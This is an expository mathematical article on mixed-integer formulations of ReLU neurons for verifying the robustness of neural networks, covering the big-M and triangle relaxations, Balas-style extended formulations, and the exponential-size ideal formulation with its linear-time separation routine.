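# Ideal convex-hull formulations and cutting planes for a single ReLU neuron, and their limits for whole networks

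## ReLU neurons, robustness verification and mixed-integer formulations

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a building block of neural networks. It takes n numbers x = (x1, …, xn), computes the weighted sum f(x) = w·x + b, called the *pre-activation*, and outputs y = max(0, f(x)). Training determines the weights w and the bias b, which then stay constant. The neuron is active when the pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative; at zero it can be called either. Fang and Serra (2026) note in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that the ReLU became the most common nonlinearity in deep learning within a few years of its adoption around 2010, and became less dominant only when the transformers and diffusion models behind generative AI arrived.

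A feedforward network arranges such neurons in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer as input, and the last layer usually omits the max and outputs its weighted sums directly. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example in which three ReLUs compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2), and an output neuron adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x2) − max(0, −x2) equals x2, the network computes the larger of x1 and x2. With arbitrary decimal weights, it would no longer be clear from looking at the network what it computes.

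Once we fix which neurons are active, every max disappears and the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A network with N ReLUs therefore has at most 2^N affine pieces, each valid on its own polyhedron (a region with flat sides). This structure lets us model ReLU networks with mixed-integer programming, which optimises under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. How well this works depends a good deal on how tightly linear inequalities can describe one neuron.

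### The verification problem

An image classifier outputs a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. Small, deliberate changes to the input can change the prediction. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which carefully placed black and white stickers led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

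Take an image x̂, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that the network correctly assigns to class i. Can any perturbation of at most ε per pixel change the predicted class? The permitted images form a box [L, U], with Lj = max(0, x̂j − ε) and Uj = min(1, x̂j + ε) for each pixel j. For every rival class k, the question becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise logit_k(x) − logit_i(x) over all x in [L, U].

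If the maximum is negative for every k, the prediction holds throughout the box. An x with a positive value is an adversarial example. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, but verification can ignore it because it preserves the order of the logits. Only the sign of the maximum matters, so a solver can stop once it has determined the sign.

Searching for an adversarial example by following gradients takes little compute, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, determined exactly whether one existed for every MNIST test image, on several handwritten-digit classifiers. For one convolutional network at ε = 0.1, adversarial examples existed for 4.38% of the images, and a strong gradient attack found them for 4.11%. For a network with the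 same architecture, trained and tested at ε = 0.4, they existed for 48.98% and the attack found them for 39.22%, so relying on the attack alone would have overstated that network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

The 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex proved that robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. No known algorithm therefore solves every instance in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical clauses with three terms each can all be satisfied, into a question about a network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

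Verifiers usually work with a *relaxation*, a larger set that contains every output the network can produce and is easier to optimise over than the exact set. The maximum over the larger set is at least the true maximum, so a negative value proves robustness, but a positive value is inconclusive because the maximum may be at a point that no real input produces. Verifiers of this kind are *sound* (whatever they certify is true) but *incomplete* (they may fail to certify a property that holds). On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius from the incomplete verifiers they compared was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

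A *complete* verifier always settles the question given enough time, but it may not finish within a time limit. On a network of only 500 ReLUs, with 1,200 seconds per image, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that between 14.36% and 30.81% of images were vulnerable. An incomplete method matched to that network's training certified 372 images on which the complete verifier timed out.

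### What a formulation is, and what makes one good

The *graph* of a neuron is the set of all pairs (x, y) with x in the box and y = max(0, f(x)). For f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, the graph looks like a square sheet of paper with one corner folded up. The sheet stays at height 0 where x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, then rises from the crease to a height of 0.5 at the corner (1, 1).

The folded sheet is not convex, since a straight line between two of its points can leave it. Its *convex hull* is the smallest convex set that contains it, like the solid enclosed by cling film stretched tightly around the paper. An *extreme point* of a polyhedron is a corner, a point that does not lie between two other points of the polyhedron. This hull has six: the four corners of the sheet and the two ends of the crease. A *facet* is a flat side, with dimension one less than the solid. The inequalities y ≥ 0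 and y ≥ f(x) define two of the hull's facets, the underside and the raised flap. Maximising a linear function over the hull gives the same value as maximising it over the graph, so no convex description of a single neuron can give a tighter bound than the hull.

A *mixed-integer formulation* describes the graph with linear inequalities and auxiliary variables, at least one of them binary. For a ReLU, the natural binary variable is z, which equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when inactive. The inequalities define a polyhedron Q in the space of x, y and z. The formulation is correct if taking the points of Q with z = 0 or z = 1 and dropping the z coordinate gives exactly the graph. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program, the *LP relaxation*, which solvers handle quickly.

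*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) grades formulations by how good this relaxation is. A formulation is *sharp* if the projection of Q onto the (x, y) space is exactly the convex hull of the graph. It is *hereditarily sharp* if it stays sharp after any of the binary variables are fixed to 0 or 1, as a solver does during its search. It is *ideal* if every extreme point of Q has binary z. Every ideal formulation is sharp. Ideal formulations are useful in practice because a linear program over a bounded polyhedron always has an optimal solution at an extreme point, where z is already 0 or 1.

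An inequality is *valid* if every point of Q with binary z satisfies it. A valid inequality can still exclude points with fractional z, and it is called a *cutting plane*, or cut, when a solver adds it for this purpose. *Separation* is the task of finding, for a given point, an inequality of some family that the point violates, or showing that there is none. If the family is small, one can simply check every inequality. Separation is most useful when there are far too many inequalities to write down, as in the ideal description of a ReLU with many inputs.

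### One input: the ideal formulation and the triangle

With a single input x between l < 0 and u > 0, and y = max(0, x), four inequalities are enough:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ uz

Setting z = 0 turns the last line into y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0 and x ≤ 0. Setting z = 1 turns the third line into y ≤ x, which forces y = x and x ≥ 0. So the formulation is correct. Anderson and colleagues state that it is also ideal and leave the proof, which is only a few lines long, to inspection.

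The bounds 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 already follow from the four inequalities: 0 ≤ y ≤ uz gives z ≥ 0, and x ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − z) gives z ≤ 1. In three dimensions a corner needs three inequalities to hold with equality, so each corner comes from leaving out one of the four:

| Inequality left out | Corner (x, y, z) |
|---|---|
| y ≥ x | (l, 0, 0) |
| y ≥ 0 | (u, u, 1) |
| y ≤ x − l(1 − z) | (0, 0, 0) |
| y ≤ uz | (0, 0, 1) |

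Each corner satisfies the omitted inequality too, so Q is a tetrahedron with these four corners, and z is binary at all of them.

A formulation can be sharp without being ideal. For example, we can enlarge the tetrahedron to include the extra vertex (l, 0, ½). The formulation is still correct because the slices at z = 0 and z = 1 don't change. The projection onto the (x, y) plane doesn't change either, because it already contained (l, 0). But a solver that minimises x may now return z = ½, which gives the right minimum but leaves the neuron's state undecided.

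That shadow is worth computing. From y ≤ uz we get z ≥ y/u. The right-hand side of y ≤ x − l(1 − z) shrinks as z grows, because l is negative, so the most permissive choice is z = y/u. Substituting it and rearranging leaves y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). For a neuron with several inputs, the pre-activation f(x) takes the place of x, and the result is the *triangle relaxation*:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ f(x),  y ≤ u(f(x) − l)/(u − l).

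In the plane of pre-activation and output, these inequalities define the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves in detail that this triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU over [l, u] and that its upper edge is a facet. The approximation goes back to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017). In the running example, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper inequality is y ≤ 0.25(x1 + x2). The triangle is the tightest possible convex description when the pre-activation is all we know about the input. When a neuron has several inputs, we know more than this, and the formulation obtained by the same substitution of f(x) for x is no longer sharp.

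To model a whole network, one writes such a formulation for each neuron and uses each layer's output variables as the next layer's input variables. The combined formulation is correct, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it is not necessarily ideal, even if the formulation for each neuron is.

### Where the bounds come from

These formulations require bounds l and u on w·x + b. For a neuron in the first layer, both can be computed exactly. Let Ľ be the corner of the box where w·x is smallest (take Lj where wj ≥ 0 and Uj where wj < 0) and Ŭ the opposite corner. Then l = w·Ľ + b and u = w·Ŭ + b. *Interval arithmetic* applies the same rule to later layers, using the output bounds of one layer as the input box of the next. The bounds remain valid but become looser, because the rule treats the inputs of a neuron as independent when they all depend on the same image.

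Suppose the two inputs of the running example are themselves ReLU outputs, y1 = max(0, t) and y2 = max(0, −t), with t between −1 and 1. Each lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives the bounds −1.5 and 0.5 for y1 + y2 − 1.5. But y1 and y2 are never both positive, so their sum is |t|, which is at most 1. The true upper bound is therefore −0.5, and the neuron always outputs 0. A linear program over the triangle relaxations also gives this bound, because the triangles imply y1 ≤ (t + 1)/2 and y2 ≤ (1 − t)/2, which add up to y1 + y2 ≤ 1.

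A neuron is *stable* if its bounds determine the sign of f(x). If u ≤ 0 we can replace it with y = 0, and if l ≥ 0 with y = f(x). Both are linear, so only *unstable* neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need binary variables and add to the combinatorial difficulty. In the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, running time correlated much more strongly with the number of unstable neurons than with network size. Two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, but trained differently, had on average 121 and 546 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 and 136 seconds. A network ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs, had 312 unstable neurons and took 46 seconds.

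Tight bounds matter for unstable neurons too. In an example from Fang and Serra, u = 1000, so the relaxation can satisfy y ≤ uz with y = 1 and z = 0.001. The neuron is active, but z is almost 0, its value for an inactive neuron. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Using a linear program for each bound requires two per neuron, and each layer has to wait for the one before. Exact mixed-integer programs give the best possible bounds, but Fang and Serra warn that solving them can take as much computation as solving the original problem. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined, which roughly halved their total time on the same network.

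*Bound propagation* lies between the two. It gives each unstable neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound in terms of its pre-activation, then substitutes these backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients, so there is no linear program to solve. The example above, where adding two inequalities cancelled t, was a case of bound propagation. The upper bound is the top edge of the triangle. Neurons that enter with a negative coefficient need a lower bound, and the method must choose one line for it, although the triangle has two lower edges. According to Huchette and colleagues, the methods CROWN and DeepPoly pick either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ f(x), whichever leaves the smaller area. In the running example that is y ≥ 0, which leaves an area of 0.5, compared with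 0.375 for the full triangle. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes the variant α-CROWN, which tunes the linear bounds by gradient steps.

### From bounds to answers

*Branch and bound* turns any of these relaxations into a complete verifier. The solver first computes an upper bound on the objective over the whole box. If the bound is not negative, the solver picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one part with z = 0 and another with z = 1, and bounds each part. It discards a part once its upper bound is negative, and stops if it finds a genuine adversarial example. With N unstable neurons, it may have to examine up to 2^N combinations. A tighter relaxation lets the solver discard parts earlier but requires more computation on each, so whether it saves time overall is an empirical question.

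Current verifiers combine all of these techniques. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the winner, α,β-CROWN, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search and tightens the bounds with cutting planes. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer formulation with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

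The same formulations are also used to embed trained networks in larger optimisation models. An engineer who has no formula for some quantity, or whose formula is too awkward for a solver, can train a small ReLU network to approximate it and put the network in the model instead. Fang and Serra's tutorial lists examples that include the output of offshore oil wells, the chance that a student accepts a scholarship and the palatability of a diet. Several software packages now write the constraints automatically. In these applications the user needs the best decision itself, not just the sign of the optimum. However, the solver tends to select inputs for which the network's predictions are too favourable. In the tutorial's experiment on advertising budgets, the predicted revenue of the chosen plan was typically higher than what the plan would really have earned.

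## The big-M formulation and its gap when a neuron has several inputs

Neurons in real networks nearly always have many inputs. The usual way to model one is to keep the four inequalities of the one-input formulation and put the pre-activation f(x) = w·x + b where the single input stood:

- y ≥ f(x)
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ f(x) − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ uz

with x in the box [L, U] and z either 0 or 1. This is the *big-M formulation*. M is the traditional letter for a constant large enough to switch an inequality off, and here −l and u play that role: the last inequality has no effect when z = 1, and the third has none when z = 0.

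The constants must be valid bounds, and preferably tight ones. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, the correct values are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. If we entered u = 0.4, the model would exclude the corner (1, 1), where the true output is 0.5, and a verifier could miss an adversarial example there. If we entered −10 and 10 to be safe, the model would still be correct, but its relaxation would allow y = 4.75 at the input (1, 0), where the true output is 0. Fang and Serra warn that overly large constants also cause numerical trouble. Many solvers therefore accept *indicator constraints*, rules of the form "if z = 0 then y ≤ 0", and compute the constants automatically.

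Big-M needs one binary variable and a few inequalities per neuron, regardless of the number of inputs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) and *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) both say it is still the most common choice in the literature, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes this to its simplicity.

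### Why the formulation stops being sharp

Letting z be fractional and eliminating it gives the triangle relaxation. A pair (x, y) satisfies it exactly when x is in the box and (f(x), y) is in the triangle, so two inputs with the same pre-activation have the same range of permitted outputs, wherever they are in the box. In the single-neuron hull, which is the convex hull of all true pairs (x, y), two such inputs can have different ranges.

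Take the input (1, 0) in the running example. The big-M relaxation is

y ≥ x1 + x2 − 1.5,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z,  y ≤ 0.5z.

With z = 0.5, both upper bounds equal 0.25 at this input, so the relaxation allows y = 0.25. Yet Anderson and colleagues, from whom the example comes, point out that every true pair satisfies y ≤ 0.5·x2. If the neuron is inactive, y = 0 and the inequality holds because x2 ≥ 0. If it is active, y = x1 + x2 − 1.5, which is at most x2 − 0.5 because x1 ≤ 1, and x2 − 0.5 is at most 0.5·x2 because x2 ≤ 1. Since the inequality is linear, it also holds for all mixtures of true pairs, and therefore throughout the hull. At (1, 0) it gives y ≤ 0, which rules out 0.25.

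The 0.25 is the height of the triangle's top edge at the pre-activation of (1, 0). That pre-activation is −0.5, halfway between −1.5, where the ReLU outputs 0, and 0.5, where it outputs 0.5. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have pre-activations −1.5 and 0.5, and at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), an output of 0.25 is in the hull. The triangle also allows 0.25 at (1, 0), but only because (1, 0) has the same pre-activation as (0.5, 0.5).

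According to Huchette and colleagues, the gap arises because the formulation links the bounds on the individual inputs to z only in aggregate, through l and u. With a single input there is nothing to aggregate, and the formulation is ideal.

The difference affects the solver's bound when the rest of the model favours such points. For example, if we maximise 2y + x1 − x2, the true maximum is 1, but the big-M relaxation gives 1.5, at x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5. Branching once on z closes this gap, since the maximum is 1 in both branches, but a network may need the same step at hundreds of neurons.

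Some sources nevertheless call big-M ideal. Gokavarapu does so in the heading of a theorem that involves only the pre-activation, the output and the binary variable. The proof shows only that the relaxation projects onto the triangle, which is sharpness under the definitions of Anderson and colleagues. The stronger claim, that big-M is ideal, is also true for these three variables, because the tetrahedron of the one-input case has binary z at all four corners. Big-M is neither sharp nor ideal once the model keeps the inputs separate. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) avoids the confusion by describing big-M as the convex hull over the single aggregated variable w·x.

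### How large the gap can be

In the running example, y ≤ 0.5·x1 is also valid by symmetry, so the hull lies on or below 0.5·min(x1, x2). The hull reaches this bound everywhere. If x1 ≥ x2, x is a mixture of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) with weights x2, x1 − x2 and 1 − x1. Only (1, 1) has a positive output, 0.5, so the mixture has height 0.5·x2. The triangle relaxation allows 0.25(x1 + x2), the average of the two bounds, so the gap is 0.25·|x1 − x2|. It is zero on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and largest at the other two corners. The relaxation is about 57% larger than the hull by volume.

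Similarly, for every unstable neuron, the gap between the relaxation and the hull is largest at a corner of the box. At a given input x, the highest output the relaxation allows is an affine function of x, and the highest output in the hull is a concave function of x because the hull is convex. The gap is an affine function minus a concave one, so it is convex, and a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. This makes precise a remark by Anderson and colleagues that big-M is particularly weak around the boundary of the box. A corner is not a weighted average of other points in the box, so the hull allows only the true output there, while the relaxation allows anything up to the top edge of the triangle. An interior input is a weighted average of many others, and the hull itself has some slack there.

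The relaxation is exact on the diagonal from Ľ to Ŭ, the corners with the smallest and largest pre-activation, because convex combinations of the true outputs at these corners form the top edge of the triangle. For a neuron with one input, this diagonal is the whole box. When two or more inputs have non-zero weights, the box has other corners whose pre-activations lie strictly between l and u, and at each of these the relaxation allows outputs above the true one. Big-M is therefore sharp for an unstable neuron only if just one input has a non-zero weight.

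Anderson and colleagues also show that the error can be arbitrarily large. Let f be the sum of n inputs, n even, each between −γ and γ, and consider the corner x = (γ, −γ, …, γ, −γ). The positive and negative entries cancel, so f(x) = 0 and the hull forces y = 0. The bounds on f are l = −γn and u = γn. With z = ½, both upper inequalities of big-M become y ≤ γn/2, so the relaxation allows an output of γn/2. This grows without limit as γ increases, even with two inputs.

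Increasing γ also stretches the neuron's whole range, so the error stays at half the largest possible output, γn. For any neuron, the error is at most −lu/(u − l), the height of the triangle above its lower corner at zero. It reaches this limit when some corner of the box has a pre-activation of exactly 0. (In the running example, the limit is 0.375 and the actual maximum is 0.25.) The second example is worrying because its corner is typical. At a corner with pre-activation s, the error is (γn − |s|)/2. With n = 100, the average of |s| over all corners is only about 8γ, because most corners have nearly as many positive entries as negative ones. The average error is therefore about 46γ, close to the maximum of 50γ.

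The gap also appears outside mixed-integer solvers. Anderson and colleagues note in the conference version of their work that the convex relaxations used for verification until then are equivalent to big-M once z is eliminated. A verifier that bounds each neuron by lines around the triangle has at least the same gap, and tuning the slopes of those lines cannot remove it.

### Splitting the input into two copies

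An older technique, which goes back to Egon Balas's work on unions of polyhedra, does close the gap. The graph of the neuron is the union of two flat pieces: an inactive piece, where f(x) ≤ 0 and y = 0, and an active piece, where f(x) ≥ 0 and y = f(x). Both pieces are convex, so every point of the hull is a mixture of one point from each. Call the two inputs p and q and give them weights 1 − z and z:

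x = (1 − z)p + zq,  y = z·f(q).

These equations multiply variables with each other, which a linear formulation cannot do. The way around this is to treat the products themselves as variables, x^off = (1 − z)p and x^on = zq. Multiplying the conditions on p and q by their weights gives the *extended formulation*, also known as the "multiple choice" formulation:

- x = x^off + x^on
- w·x^off + b(1 − z) ≤ 0
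- y = w·x^on + bz and y ≥ 0
- L(1 − z) ≤ x^off ≤ U(1 − z)
- Lz ≤ x^on ≤ Uz

with z either 0 or 1. When z = 0, the last line forces x^on = 0, so y = 0, x^off is the whole input, and the second line requires f(x) ≤ 0. When z = 1, the roles swap and y = f(x).

Anderson and colleagues take the proof that this formulation is ideal from Balas, but for a ReLU we can prove it directly by reversing the construction. For any point of the relaxation with 0 < z < 1, let p = x^off/(1 − z) and q = x^on/z. Dividing the inequalities by the same weights shows that p and q both lie in the box, with f(p) ≤ 0 and f(q) ≥ 0. The original point is therefore a mixture of two other points that satisfy the formulation, one with input p, output 0 and z = 0, and one with input q, output f(q) and z = 1. An extreme point cannot be such a mixture, so every extreme point has binary z. *Small and Strong Formulations for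 Unions of Convex Sets* (Vielma, 2017) proves the corresponding result for unions of general convex sets.

At the input (1, 0), the first coordinates of the two copies must add up to 1. Their upper limits, 1 − z and z, also add up to 1, so both coordinates must be at their limits. This gives x^on = (z, 0) and y = z − 1.5z = −0.5z. Since y cannot be negative, z = 0 and y = 0, which is the correct output. Limiting each copied coordinate separately therefore rules out the positive values of y that l and u allowed.

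We could also copy only the sum w·x instead of each input. Tsay and colleagues prove that eliminating the copies then gives the big-M formulation again, so the extra strength comes entirely from copying the inputs separately. They use this to build formulations between the two extremes, with one copy for each group of inputs.

### What the copies cost

One copy per neuron is enough, because x^on = x − x^off. For a single neuron with n inputs that means n additional continuous variables, which looks harmless. In a network, however, every neuron needs its own copy of the previous layer. If the network has m_0 inputs and its layers have m_1, …, m_r neurons, Anderson and colleagues count

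- m_0 + Σ m_i continuous variables for big-M, and
- m_0 + Σ (m_{i−1} + 1)·m_i for the extended formulation.

The first number grows with the number of neurons and the second with the number of connections, so doubling the width of every layer roughly doubles the first and quadruples the second. Both formulations have one binary variable per neuron. In a convolutional network, where each neuron receives only a small patch of the previous layer, only the inputs with non-zero weights need to be copied, but the difference remains large. The second network in the table below is the larger of the two in the conference paper.

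| Network for 28 × 28 images | Neurons | Connections | Continuous variables, big-M | Continuous variables, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers of 100 | 200 | 88,400 | 984 | 89,384 |
| Two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 | 3,604 | 328,064 | 4,388 | 332,452 |

These counts leave out the linear output layer and include stable neurons, which a solver would remove first. On the convolutional network, Anderson and colleagues could not solve even the LP relaxation of the extended formulation within 30 minutes.

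Size may not be the only problem, since Vielma reports that formulations with copied variables usually perform much worse in practice than big-M although they are only moderately larger. According to Vielma, the folklore explanation among people who work with such solvers is the copies and the block structure they create. Anderson and colleagues suspect *degeneracy*, which means that more inequalities hold with equality at a corner than are needed to determine it. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, can then take many steps without leaving a corner. The extended formulation has plenty of degeneracy. When z = 0, all 2n inequalities in Lz ≤ x^on ≤ Uz hold with equality, although n of them would fix x^on at zero, and when z = 1 the same happens to x^off. Tsay and colleagues say more generally that the subproblems in branch and bound become harder.

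No experiment in these sources isolates the cause, so "folklore" is a fair word for it. The pattern also isn't universal. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, the extended formulation was faster than big-M on one small network and slower on a second with the same architecture but sparser weights. Still, Vielma writes that the experience was common enough to create considerable interest in eliminating the copies without losing strength. Anderson and colleagues did this for a ReLU over a box, but their formulation needs exponentially many inequalities.

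## The ideal formulation of one neuron and its linear-time separation

The formulation that Anderson and colleagues found for a ReLU over a box uses the same variables as big-M: the inputs x, the output y and one binary z. For every subset I of the n inputs, it contains the inequality

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} w_iŬ_i)·z.

As before, Ľ and Ŭ are the corners of the box where the pre-activation is smallest and largest. Inputs with zero weight don't affect the neuron, so we can leave them out and assume that every w_i is non-zero. The formulation then has 2^n upper bounds on y. The only other constraints are y ≥ f(x), y ≥ 0 and the bounds on x and z.

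Two of them are old acquaintances. When I is empty, the right-hand side is (w·Ŭ + b)z, which is uz. When I contains every input, it is w·x + bz − (1 − z)w·Ľ, which equals f(x) − l(1 − z). These are the two upper bounds of big-M, so big-M is the same formulation with the other 2^n − 2 inequalities missing. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, the full list is short:

| Subset I | Inequality |
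|---|---|
| empty | y ≤ 0.5z |
| {1} | y ≤ x1 − 0.5z |
| {2} | y ≤ x2 − 0.5z |
| {1, 2} | y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z |

The two middle rows are new. Adding y ≤ x2 − 0.5z to y ≤ 0.5z gives 2y ≤ x2, or equivalently y ≤ 0.5·x2, the inequality that excluded the false output 0.25 at the input (1, 0).

### Eliminating the copied inputs

The family comes from the extended formulation, which splits the input into an inactive part x^off and an active part x^on and sets y = w·x^on + bz. Take a fixed x in the box and a fixed z between 0 and 1. Which values of y are possible? Since x^off = x − x^on, only x^on is left to choose, and each of its coordinates has two lower and two upper limits:

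- L_i z ≤ x_i^on ≤ U_i z
- x_i − U_i(1 − z) ≤ x_i^on ≤ x_i − L_i(1 − z)

If w_i is positive, y grows with x_i^on and the upper limits restrict it. If w_i is negative, the lower limits do. The notation Ľ and Ŭ covers both cases at once: the largest possible value of w_i x_i^on is the smaller of

A_i = w_i(x_i − Ľ_i(1 − z)) and B_i = w_iŬ_i z.

We can choose the coordinates independently of each other, so the highest possible output is the sum of these maxima plus bz:

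y ≤ bz + Σ_i min(A_i, B_i).

This one inequality is the complete upper bound, but it isn't linear. We can replace it with linear inequalities because a sum of minima is the minimum over all ways of picking one term from each pair. With two inputs, min(A_1, B_1) + min(A_2, B_2) is the smallest of A_1 + A_2, A_1 + B_2, B_1 + A_2 and B_1 + B_2. With n inputs there are 2^n such sums, one for each set I of inputs for which we pick A_i, and y can't exceed any of them. Writing out these inequalities gives exactly the family above.

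Anderson and colleagues derived the ideal formulation by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Eliminating each copied input doubles the number of upper bounds on y. Tsay and colleagues repeated the derivation for inputs that share copies in groups. In the resulting bound, each group contributes the smaller of the sum of its A_i and the sum of its B_i. With a single group, the bound is bz + min(Σ A_i, Σ B_i), which is big-M. The ideal formulation gives each input its own group, so its advantage over big-M is the difference between min(Σ A_i, Σ B_i) and Σ min(A_i, B_i). A formulation with N groups amounts to selecting 2^N of the ideal formulation's 2^n inequalities in advance.

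### Why the lower bounds stay as they are

The extended formulation also requires the inactive part to satisfy w·x^off + b(1 − z) ≤ 0. Substituting x^off = x − x^on gives f(x) ≤ w·x^on + bz, which is y ≥ f(x) because y = w·x^on + bz. The corresponding requirement on the active part is y ≥ 0.

There is one more source of lower bounds. The limits on x_i^on also restrict w_i x_i^on from below, and this produces a mirror image of the family, one inequality for each I:

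y ≥ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ŭ_i(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} w_iĽ_i)·z.

All of these are redundant because y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x) already imply them. For fixed x, the right-hand side is an affine function of z. At z = 0 it equals the sum of w_i(x_i − Ŭ_i) over I, which is at most 0. At z = 1 it equals the pre-activation with the inputs outside I set to the values that minimize it, which is at most f(x). For z between 0 and 1, it is therefore at most z·f(x), which never exceeds max(0, f(x)).

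As x^on varies within its limits, w·x^on takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so each y that satisfies the remaining inequalities has a matching x^on. The new formulation is therefore the exact projection of the extended one onto x, y and z.

Idealness survives this projection because we keep z. Every corner of a projected polytope is the projection of at least one corner of the original, and the corners of the extended formulation all have binary z. In the running example, the projected polytope has eight corners. Five have z = 0 and y = 0, at the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The other three have z = 1, at (1, 1) with y = 0.5 and at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) with y = 0. The false point x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5, which is a corner of the big-M relaxation, lies outside this polytope.

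A sharp formulation is easier to get than an ideal one. If we add y ≤ 0.5·x1 and y ≤ 0.5·x2 to big-M, the projection onto x and y is the single-neuron hull. But at the input (1, 0), where the neuron is inactive, the constraint y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z still permits y = 0 with any z up to 2/3. The point with z = 2/3 is a corner, so a linear program can return it and leave the solver to branch on a neuron whose output is already correct. The inequality y ≤ x2 − 0.5z forces z = 0 at this input.

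### Every inequality is a facet

Anderson and colleagues prove that each of the 2^n inequalities defines a facet, so no shorter list can describe the same relaxation without extra variables. The relaxation has n + 2 dimensions, one for each input and one each for y and z. A facet has dimension n + 1, so proving that an inequality defines one requires finding n + 2 affinely independent points of the formulation at which the inequality holds with equality.

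To find them, insert the true points into the inequality for a given I. For an inactive neuron, with y = 0 and z = 0, it becomes

0 ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i).

Equality holds when every input in I is at Ľ_i, and the inputs outside I can move as long as the neuron stays inactive. For an active neuron, with y = f(x) and z = 1, it becomes

f(x) ≤ f(x) + Σ_{i∉I} w_i(Ŭ_i − x_i).

Now the inputs outside I must be at Ŭ_i and those in I are free. (These two lines also show that the inequality is valid, since no term in either sum is negative.)

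The proof starts with the points (x, y, z) = (Ľ, 0, 0) and (Ŭ, u, 1). For each input outside I, it adds a copy of the first point with that input moved slightly away from Ľ_i. For each input in I, it adds a copy of the second point with that input moved slightly away from Ŭ_i and y adjusted to match. That makes n + 2 points. They are affinely independent because each of the n small moves changes a different input. The moves must be small enough to leave the neuron's state unchanged, which is possible because l < 0 < u. For I = {2} in the running example, the four points are

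- x = (0, 0), y = 0, z = 0
- x = (1, 1), y = 0.5, z = 1
- x = (ε, 0), y = 0, z = 0
- x = (1, 1 − ε), y = 0.5 − ε, z = 1

and y = x2 − 0.5z at all of them.

The inequalities that define the facets of a full-dimensional polyhedron are unique up to scaling, so any linear description of this relaxation in x, y and z must contain all 2^n of them. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is about 10^236. A neuron in a convolutional layer whose input is a patch of 4 × 4 pixels needs 65,536. The smaller test network of Anderson and colleagues has 676 such neurons in its first layer, which together would need about 44 million inequalities. The extended formulation describes the same set with a number of inequalities proportional to n, which is possible because the projection of a polyhedron with few facets can have very many.

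### Finding the most violated inequality

Fortunately, a solver never needs the whole list. Suppose it has solved a linear program and obtained values for x, y and z. Every inequality in the family has y alone on the left, so the most violated one is the one with the smallest right-hand side. We already know how to minimise the right-hand side, because it is a sum with one independent choice per input: take A_i if it is smaller than B_i, and B_i otherwise. The set I then consists of the inputs with

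w_i x_i < w_i(Ľ_i(1 − z) + Ŭ_i z).

If y exceeds the resulting right-hand side, the solver has found the most violated inequality and can add it as a cut. Otherwise, the point satisfies all 2^n inequalities. The routine needs a few arithmetic operations per input, so its running time grows linearly with n, as does the time to evaluate the neuron. Violation is measured here by how much y exceeds the right-hand side, so the most violated inequality may not be the one whose boundary is geometrically farthest from the point.

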